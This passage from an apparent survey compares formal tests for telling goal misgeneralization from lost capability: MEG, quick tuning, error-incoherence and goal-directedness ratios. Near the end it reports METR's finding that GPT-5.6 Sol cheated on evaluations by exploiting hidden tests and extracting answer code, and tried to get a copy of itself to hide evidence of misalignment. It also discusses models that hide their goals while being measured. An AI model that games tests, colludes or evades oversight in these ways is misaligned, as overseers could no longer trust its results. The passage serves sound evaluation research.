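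Such choices are hard to avoid by including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight, because a short program can contain a general recipe for turning goals into actions. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device whose program is longer by a fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem uses a similar construction. Penalising programs that take long to run weakens this effect, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the calculation does not penalise agents for the computation that planning requires. To correct this, they suggest penalising complicated goals twice as heavily. They describe the resulting probability as subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

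Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They also considered modelling a goal-seeker as whatever a learning algorithm would produce if trained on a given goal, which would be more realistic but is impossible to compute in practice. Anyone who uses the test must therefore supply a weighted list of goals, a weighted list of devices and a model of how goal-seekers make mistakes, as well as the loss.

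### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

A yes-or-no verdict does not show how strongly a system pursues a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of this strength called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given reward than by guessing at random.

The prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of return that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. In the games considered here, these policies form a family $\pi_\beta$ with a single dial, $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best actions more and more reliably. For a single choice,

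$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{Z_\beta(s)},$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Z_\beta(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of this prediction is $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2\approx-0.50$, compared with $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$ for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

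For the present problem, the formula has an important consequence. Substituting the expression for $\pi_\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}[\log Z_\beta(s)] .$$

In a single step, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected reward. Over many steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so MEG depends on the policy only through its expected return. In a fixed environment, two policies with the same intended return therefore have the same MEG towards the intended reward. Policies A and B have equal scores as well as equal losses.

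Applying MEG to a second goal makes it informative. Suppose a mouse faces four exits, with cheese behind one chosen at random and a bell behind one chosen independently. One mouse picks an exit at random, and another always goes to the bell. Both find the cheese a quarter of the time and score 0 towards it. The random mouse also scores 0 towards the bell, but the bell-seeking mouse scores $\log4\approx1.39$.

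The score also does not show whether a policy pursues a goal or avoids it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the reversed reward predicts its behaviour perfectly. This is another example of the negated pair of planner and reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

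When the goal is unknown, the observer chooses a class of reward functions and reports the highest score that any of them achieves. If rewards may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because the class then includes the tailored reward $R_\pi$. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting rewards depend only on chosen features of the environment. The result depends on which features the observer chooses. In the coin game, recording the agent's position would reveal that policy A competently pursues something other than the coin, but recording only whether the agent touched the coin would not.

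The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must walk from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping on a cliff square and loses 1 for any other square. When the goal is unknown, the method trains a small neural network to find the reward that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The search may miss the best reward, so it gives only a lower bound on how well a reward can predict that behaviour.

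A policy that was optimal for the game's own reward could still appear to have another goal. When the goal region was four squares long, the optimal policy scored 18.9 towards the true reward and 35.4 towards the reward that the network found, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts this behavior more precisely, since fewer policies do well on it. Showing misgeneralization therefore requires both a goal that fits the agent's behavior better than the intended one and poor performance on the intended objective.

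Clumsiness can similarly make an agent appear to have the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that pursued the game's reward but acted randomly with probability $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the score towards the game's reward was only 2.4, while the score towards the best reward the network found was 26.1. Since the first score depends only on the return, a few random steps beside a cliff could lower it sharply. An engineer who took the best-fitting reward as the agent's goal would conclude that the goal was wrong when the agent was only making slips. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, so a low score on its own could mean either weak pursuit of a goal or poor execution.

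Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that behavioural measures of this kind confuse being directed towards a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a maze without cheese, and a stone in place of the mouse. MEG assigns the stone no goal, because any system that cannot affect a reward scores 0 for that reward. Every behaviour in the maze without cheese also scores 0, so the score cannot be used to tell which mice would have gone for cheese. The same is true of an agent walled in by obstacles it cannot cross. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

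Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely an observer should describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese or any food. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, since Orseau and colleagues already call their definition relative. An engineer needs only that the model fit well across the situations the system will meet.

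But a goal that fits an agent's behaviour in the situations where MEG was measured may not fit it elsewhere. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour when the distribution shifts, but leave this to future work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* instead calls an agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every possible shift. For example, a weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed at zero must stop reporting calm and estimate the wind from its other instruments. This definition is exact, but a coin agent that stumbled over one new kind of obstacle would fail it for every goal that requires passing that obstacle.

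### Quick tuning

All these scores measure what a system does, but a system may have skills it doesn't use. Shah and colleagues test for unused skills by tuning the model, for example by changing the prompt or training on a small amount of new data. They count a model as *capable* of a task if tuning it to do the task takes little time compared with learning the task from scratch.

Their definition of goal misgeneralization applies only if the model is capable, in this sense, of doing what the intended goal requires. Langosco and colleagues do not include this condition, so the two definitions classify some failures differently.

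| Behaviour on the target | Quick tuning produces the intended behaviour | Quick tuning does not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fits some other goal | Goal misgeneralization under both definitions | Goal misgeneralization for Langosco and colleagues, loss of capability for Shah and colleagues |
| Fits no substantial goal | Not goal misgeneralization under either, though the model is formally "capable" | Loss of capability under both |

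The lower left cell is awkward. Suppose the sphere agent, stuck at the top of the map with its view upside down, recovered after a few minutes of further training. By this definition, it would have had the capability all along, even though it failed because it could not find its way. The experiment did not include such training, so we do not know whether the agent would recover.

To apply the definition, one could compare amounts of training. Let $N_{\text{tune}}$ be the number of steps that the existing system needs to reach an agreed standard, and $N_{\text{scratch}}$ the number that a new system needs. The model is capable if

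$$\frac{N_{\text{tune}}}{N_{\text{scratch}}}\le\kappa$$

for some threshold $\kappa$. Shah and colleagues specify neither the threshold nor the standard. If learning to fetch coins from scratch takes 200 million steps, an agent that needs 2 million more has presumably kept most of the skill, and one that needs 150 million has not. The definition does not decide the case of an agent that needs 40 million. Shah and colleagues hope that others will find a better one.

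The ratio also measures a skill as a whole. If the coin agent has no internal representation of coins, as Trinh and colleagues suspect, it has to learn to recognise them during tuning. This might still take only a small fraction of the original training because the agent can already run and jump. The agent would then count as capable even though it couldn't recognise coins before tuning.

Success after tuning is also ambiguous, because the extra training may change the goal, teach a skill or do both. If policies A and B both fetch coins after tuning on the altered levels, A has probably acquired a new goal and B a new skill, but their final behaviour is the same. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels largely prevented the failure in CoinRun agents, but this result doesn't resolve the ambiguity because those agents trained with the altered levels from the start.

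A more careful test would keep the skill out of the tuning data. An experimenter could tune the agent on flat levels with coins in random places and then test it on levels full of pits. If it fetched coins across the pits, this would show that policy A had kept its ability to jump, because the agent could not have learned to cross pits on flat levels. The test would still rely on the assumption that tuning did not damage or replace that skill.

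### The cost of training a replacement

Quick tuning checks whether a system has the skill that the *intended* task requires. William_S, a reader of *2-D Robustness*, suggested a retraining test that instead measures competence at whatever the system is actually doing. The test infers a reward from the system's behaviour and counts the training steps a new system needs to match the original on that reward. A higher count means the original was more competent. The test was meant to rely less on human judgement and more on the system's own way of categorising the world.

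The proposal works well on policies A and B in simple cases. For A, the inferred reward might be for reaching the right-hand end, and a new system would need a lot of practice to match A. If B always jams against the first obstacle, a method that assumes rational behaviour will wrongly infer that B's goal is to stand there. But a new system could quickly learn to do the same, so B would still get a low score for competence.

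This success depends on B failing in a simple way. A damaged network could instead make a different, apparently senseless movement in each of thousands of situations. If the inferred reward is for making exactly those movements, a new system may need a very long time to match it. The count would then be high because the behaviour is hard to copy, even though the network achieves nothing. Restricting the list of possible rewards prevents this, but the result then depends largely on which rewards are allowed.

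The count also depends on which of several suitable rewards the experimenter infers. Policy A's behaviour fits both a reward given only at the end of the level and a small reward for each step to the right. Langosco and colleagues expect goals with more frequent rewards to be easier to learn, so inferring the per-step reward would probably give a lower count for the same policy. A different learning algorithm or starting network could also change the count.

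William_S suggested that the new system might instead imitate the original's actions directly. This would avoid inferring a reward, but it would be less clear when the copy had become as competent as the original. He thought a second network, trained to tell the two apart, might be used to test this. Such a test could show that the copy behaves like the original, but not that either is competent at anything.

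Inferring a reward from behaviour requires assuming how rational the system is, but the test is meant to measure how competent it is. The count can be useful even if the assumption isn't perfectly accurate, as policy B shows, but we can't check the assumption using the count alone.

### Improving the planner

Some systems, like the planner that Ngo and colleagues describe, have separate parts for predicting the world and judging outcomes. They warn that better predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse if the planner's reward estimates are biased. One could test this by improving the predictions, leaving the reward estimates unchanged and measuring the intended return.

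A rise in return would not by itself show that the goal was right. Suppose policy A comes from such a planner, and an early version often falls into pits on its way to the end, touching only 25 coins in 100 levels. With better predictions, it reaches the end every time and touches 40 coins, so its return rises even though it still does not aim for them.

The level at which the return stops rising is more informative. With perfect predictions and a thorough search for the best plan, the agent maximizes its estimated reward. Any remaining regret is the goal part of the split described earlier, $J^R(\pi^*_R)-J^R(\pi^*_g)$. For policy A, it would be 0.6 if each coin is worth 1. A planner with the right goal would have none. The experimenter would not have to guess $g$, because the planner contains it.

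This test works only if the search is thorough. With a weak search, the robot with a hand-written reward would also stop improving before reaching the best possible return, and an engineer who assumed its search was good would wrongly blame its goal. The test also assumes that someone can improve one part without changing what the other does. In the CoinRun agent, the actor and critic share most of their network, and neither is a separate model of how the world changes.

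Even in systems with separate parts, the division between goal and capability may not match the division between the parts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose intermediate targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting mistaken estimates reduces both goal and capability failures. Estimating whether a target is reachable requires an understanding of the agent's own abilities, and better estimates also make the agent less likely to choose a bad target. This does not refute Ngo and colleagues, whose warning concerns an error in the final reward rather than in intermediate targets. But if an engineer repaired the estimator and the agent stopped heading for the wrong places, the engineer could not conclude that the agent's final goal had been wrong.

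## Measurements on language models

Most of the tests above need a list of goals that a system might be pursuing. Such a list is hard to write for a language model, which people use for tasks as different as answering medical questions and repairing software. It is easier to give the model the same task many times and see whether it always fails the same way.

Alexander Hägele and colleagues took this approach in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They asked whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

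### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The measurement uses a standard decomposition from statistics. Take a question with four possible answers. Write the correct answer as a list $y$, with a 1 in the correct position and 0 elsewhere, and the model's response as a list $f$ of the probabilities it gives to the four answers. Let $\bar f$ be the average of $f$ over many attempts. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

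The squared bias measures how far the model's average response is from the correct answer. The variance measures how much the separate attempts scatter around that average. The researchers then define

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} .$$

The score ranges from 0, when the model makes exactly the same error every time, to 1, when its average response is correct and all the error comes from scatter. Because the formula divides by the total error, a very accurate model and a very poor one can have the same score. The researchers chose this so that they could study the kind of error separately from its amount. For most of their multiple-choice results, they used a similar split based on logarithms of the probabilities, which showed the same broad patterns.

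The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), and questions such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. The models attempted each one at least 30 times. For the science and exam questions, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness in how a model produces text. When they took 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the averages over the whole benchmark stabilized after about 30 answers per question, though the scores for single questions sometimes did not.

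### Reasoning length and model size

The clearest result, across all these tasks and models, is that variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took.

One reader thought it obvious that slips account for a larger share of error on harder tasks, since harder tasks take longer and lead to more slips, while nothing about them should make a model more inclined to pursue a wrong goal. The researchers partly answered this by splitting the attempts at each question at their median length, which keeps the difficulty fixed. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

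This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it was already unsure. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, and this result fits that explanation better. Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias did not change. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this remedy, because it usually cannot repeat an action and average the results.

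The effect of model size was mixed. The researchers grouped the exam questions by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made more consistent errors on the groups with short reasoning and less consistent errors on the group with the longest reasoning. They had less bias and less variance in every group, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of the error. Google's Gemma3 models showed the same tendency on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama3 models did not.

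In a cleaner setting, the researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the lowest point it ended up. Larger networks had less bias and variance, but bias fell much faster as size increased. The researchers concluded that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to sustain a long, coherent sequence of actions.

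This experiment comes closest to separating a wrong goal from lost competence, because it was meant to compare how fast a network learns its objective with how fast it learns to reach it. But every training example led to the same lowest point, so there was no proxy to learn, and a network that consistently ended up in the wrong place had most likely just imitated the algorithm badly. The networks also chose their steps without randomness, so the variance here comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same problem.

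### Two failures with the same score

A coin agent that gets stuck on the same obstacle every time would score 0 without having a wrong goal, and a language model can fail in a similar way.

Suppose two models answer a multiple-choice question about the safe dose of a drug, and the correct answer is C. The first learned the wrong dose from an unreliable website and always answers B. The second learned the correct dose, but it also learned to agree with whatever the user suggests, and this user has suggested B. Both models give the response $(0,1,0,0)$ on every attempt, so both have a squared bias of 2, a variance of 0 and an error-incoherence of 0. These values are identical even though the first model lacks the correct information and the second competently pursues a proxy objective. Repeating the question would not reveal this difference. An experimenter could reveal it with the language-model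 equivalent of moving the coin, which is to change the user's suggestion to A. Only the second model would then change its answer.

A system can also pursue one goal with perfect control and still get a high score. Suppose a coding agent faces a task with two tests and always aims to pass exactly one of them, so that it seems to be making progress but never finishes. It alternates between the two. For software tasks, the researchers record a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 and average over the tests. Each test has an average result of $\tfrac12$, so

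$$\text{bias}^2=\big(1-\tfrac12\big)^2=\tfrac14,\qquad \text{variance}=\tfrac14,\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{1/4}{1/2}=0.5 .$$

An agent that passes or fails each test as if by a coin toss gets exactly the same numbers. The full record clearly shows the difference, because the first agent passes one test in every run, while the second sometimes passes both or neither. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it treats each test separately.

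The same arithmetic works for any number of tests. If a model passes test $j$ in a share $p_j$ of its runs, the error on that test is $1-p_j$ and the variance is $p_j(1-p_j)$. For the whole task,

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sum_j (1-p_j)} .$$

This score is the average pass rate of the tests, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. If we pick one of the model's failures at random, the score is the chance that another run would pass the same test. With only one test, the score is the pass rate, so if the pass rate rises from 10% to 90%, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever the model is trying to do. An engineer deciding whether to let the model try again would find this number useful. But two agents with the same pass rate on every test always have the same score, even if one is making mistakes and the other is carrying out a plan.

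The researchers do divide the bias further:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}} .$$

The first part is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it would dominate in systems with badly specified training objectives, since the variance and the first part should both shrink as models improve.

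This division separates the effect of a flawed reward from everything else, but goal misgeneralization and lost competence both fall under $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$. If training rewarded only correct answers, the ignorant model and the agreeable model in the drug example have the same $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ and no $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$.

### The dispute over inability and propensity

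An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, made this objection soon after the paper appeared. It distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a lack of propensity (a tendency to aim at the right thing). The smallest networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody would call them misaligned. On this view, the faster fall in bias among the larger networks is not evidence that they were better aligned, so it is almost no help in predicting how a superintelligent system would fail.

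The critic also thought that the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used without qualification, invited readers to hear more than the ratio could support. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has a score close to 1, but this is a strange reason to feel reassured about its goals. A broken model that always outputs the same answer has a score of 0, which is equally uninformative. The critic further complained that the paper emphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent, when in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. (This claim was stronger at first, and the critic softened it after a reader objected.)

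One of the paper's authors replied that much of the confusion came from the name, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely. He agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment. The researchers then revised the paper and the accompanying post to use the term "error-incoherence". The post now calls the results "a piece of evidence", rather than simply evidence, that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. The researchers kept their conclusion that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the score it was trained on, deserves relatively more attention.

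Another author apologised for the hasty post but defended the paper. He said that the link between task length and inconsistent errors was extremely robust, and that he trusted trends measured in small systems more than thought experiments because such trends often hold for much larger systems. The objection about propensity puzzled him, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability could cause it. This use of the word is consistent, but it puts the ignorant model and the agreeable model in the same category, so the critic's objection stands for anyone who wants to tell them apart.

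A commenter on the critique gave a better argument for the measure. A very capable system with the wrong goal will generally know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If a powerful model's failures vary a great deal, that is evidence against it competently pursuing a wrong goal. The commenter described the existing results as extremely weak evidence of this kind, which seems about right. The inference also has exceptions, because the best strategy in many competitive situations involves chance. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock soon loses.

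The two sides also disagreed about a model that hides its goal until it can safely act on it. The critic argued that such a model could look inconsistent but friendly while being measured. The second author answered that it would be a clear case of bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome people did not want. Both can be right if they have different situations in mind. The consistent error appears where the model acts on its hidden goal, and a benchmark without such situations will not detect it. Like the expected loss, error-incoherence is an average over some distribution of tasks, and it can change completely when the distribution shifts. The revised post accepts that the method requires well-defined targets, such as exam answers and software tests, which limits what it can establish about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

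A separate response to the paper suggested an experiment that would reveal more about the causes of inconsistent errors. When a model fails late in a long task, the experimenter repeats the relevant instruction just before the step that went wrong. If the model now acts correctly, it had probably lost track of the instruction, which is a failure of capability. If it still doesn't follow the instruction, that explanation becomes less likely. Like the better experiments on game-playing agents, this one changes only one thing, and different causes would produce different results.

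In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026), a commentary on technology policy, Kinne expected the paper's claim to enter discussions about governing AI and called for closer scrutiny of it. Policymakers can conclude from the study that when models from 2025 failed at long tasks, they often failed differently on each attempt, but not that wrong goals are rare.

### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

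Telling ignorance from a wrong goal requires some independent estimate of what the model is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, get one by breaking a task into parts. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it with the ratio

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]} .$$

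Here $R_\pi$ is the return the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the return the model would achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if that is not very well, and a ratio of 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve stacking imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so for a 10 cm block, a single measurement is typically off by 1 cm and the average of 16 measurements by 0.25 cm.

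To find $R_{\text{able}}$, the researchers had the model estimate the height of one block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was its only task.

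An invented example shows why this is informative. The blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high, so the three possible two-block towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, and random choice gives 16 cm on average. Two models both build towers that average 17 cm. The first estimates heights very accurately when that is its only task, and the simulation predicts an average of 17.8 cm. The second estimates them poorly, and the simulation predicts an average of 17 cm.

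| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average tower | 17 cm | 17 cm |
| Regret (best tower is 18 cm) | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Predicted from its own measuring skill | 17.8 cm | 17 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 | 1 |

The two models have the same return and the same regret, but the ratio shows that the first has a skill it isn't using and the second is performing as well as it can.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell clearly short of a ratio of 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote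 that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor tower anyway.

The results also show that the ratio measures something different from performance. In a harder task, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while one in five of its actions went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high ratios because they did about as well as their performance on the separate parts predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their ratios were lower.

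The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not account for the shortfall, although models often get worse as that text grows. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model stayed well below what it could have achieved. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the ratio reflects a fairly stable property of a model rather than a quirk of one task.

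A low ratio shows that a model did not use skills it has, but not what it did instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and either goal would conflict directly with measuring a block 16 times. The model would then be competently pursuing a proxy. But it might instead have failed to see how the parts of the task fit together, which would be a weakness in planning. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one.

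The method also assumes that the model tries on the subtasks, and the coin game shows how it can fail when the model doesn't. Suppose we test policies A and B separately on getting past obstacles and on fetching a coin from open ground. B gets past the obstacles in only 40% of levels but always fetches the coin on open ground, so we predict that it will collect 40 coins in 100 levels. It does, and if random play collects almost none, its ratio is about 1. This is the right result for an agent that wants the coin but lacks a skill. Policy A gets past every obstacle, but on open ground it runs to the far end as usual. If it touches the coin in 40% of these trials, we predict 40 coins for A too, and its ratio is also about 1. Because A pursued the same wrong goal in the subtask, we would mistake that goal for a missing skill.

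Language models are less exposed to this problem because researchers can prompt them to do the subtask directly. Everitt and colleagues still have to assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that their results support this assumption, since otherwise the models would not have fallen so far short on the larger tasks. This is good evidence that the models used more of their capability on the subtasks, but it can't show that they used all of it. A model that used only part of its capability on every task would seem less capable than it is.

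*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not the absence of a goal. It first gives an agent ordinary capability tests, then changes its environment in controlled ways. The agent performed well under changes that left the task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its performance. The study then uses *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to test whether that activity contains information about the goal before and after the agent reasons. Probes can provide evidence that behaviour alone does not, but finding such information doesn't prove that the agent acts on it.

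### Three time horizons for one model

Everitt and colleagues could work out what a model was able to do because their tasks could be divided into simple parts. Tests of professional work can seldom be divided this way, and their results can depend heavily on how the testers interpret a competent act that breaks the rules. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an extreme case in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

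METR summarises a model's ability with its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

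The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods to get a better result without solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

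| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The last figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

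A single success rate can't show whether a model has a wrong goal or has lost competence, and the rate itself depends on how we count cheating. Suppose that on ten-hour tasks a model solves 30% honestly, cheats on 40% and fails the other 30%. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is shorter than ten hours. If we drop the runs with cheating, the rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than ten hours.

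Suppose two models both produce these results. The first could have solved every task on which it cheated, and the second could have solved none of them. Without the shortcuts, the first would succeed 70% of the time and the second 30%. But each of the three ways of counting gives the two models the same score. Counting cheating as failure treats competent pursuit of the score as inability, and counting it as success treats the ability to find a loophole as the ability to do the work. To tell the models apart, a tester would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

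Error-incoherence would not help here. If a benchmark counts only whether the hidden tests pass, an exploit that passes them counts as a success and adds nothing to the bias or the variance. If the testers mark every such run as a failure and the model cheats every time, its error-incoherence is 0, the same as for a model that never knew how to do the task.

METR does not describe the cheating as goal misgeneralization, and there is a good case for another description, although the model did skilfully pursue a proxy (passing the tests) instead of the intended objective (solving the task). Under Ngo's test, the right description depends on how such behaviour would have scored on the original reward, which is whatever OpenAI used in training. METR's score is not that reward, because the model encountered it only after training.

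If the training tasks had loopholes of their own and gave full reward for using them, the model learned exactly what it was rewarded for. The fault would then lie in the reward, and the cheating would be reward hacking that carried over to new tasks. If the training tasks had no loopholes, or if OpenAI reliably penalised their use, then passing the tests coincided with solving the task in training but not in METR's environment, and the cheating would be goal misgeneralization. Both histories could produce the same evaluation runs, so people who see only those runs can reasonably disagree about which name fits. The same distinction separates the two parts of the bias in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where the first history adds to $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ and the second to $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$.

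METR believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the model's propensities and partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. If clearer instructions stopped most of the cheating, the model would have misunderstood what was allowed more often than it knowingly broke the rules.

METR mainly evaluated capability, but it also noted other undesirable behaviour, including the concealment of misconduct. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such behaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.) METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour,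 because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than stopped misbehaving.

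## What a theory that separates the two failures would need

All of these tests apply to a finished system, and the people who run them have to supply the candidate goals or the subtasks. With a theory, developers could work out in advance how badly a system could fail in each of the two ways. Nobody seems to have proved such a theorem for neural networks, but we can state what it would have to show, and several existing results supply parts of it.

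### A separate bound for each failure

Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that training on the source produces, $R$ for the intended objective, and $J^g(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ on the target under a goal $g$. The missing theorem would say that, with high probability over the training data and the chance factors in training, there is some goal $g$ such that

$$\frac{\max_\pi J^g(\pi)-J^g(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J^g(\pi)-\min_\pi J^g(\pi)}\le\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(g,R)\le\varepsilon_{\text{goal}} .$$

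The fraction is the policy's regret under $g$, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Without the division, multiplying $g$ by a tiny number would make any regret look small. The function $d$ measures the distance between goals. The bound on regret limits capability misgeneralization because it means the policy is good at pursuing some goal $g$, and the bound on distance limits goal misgeneralization because it means $g$ is close to what the designers want.

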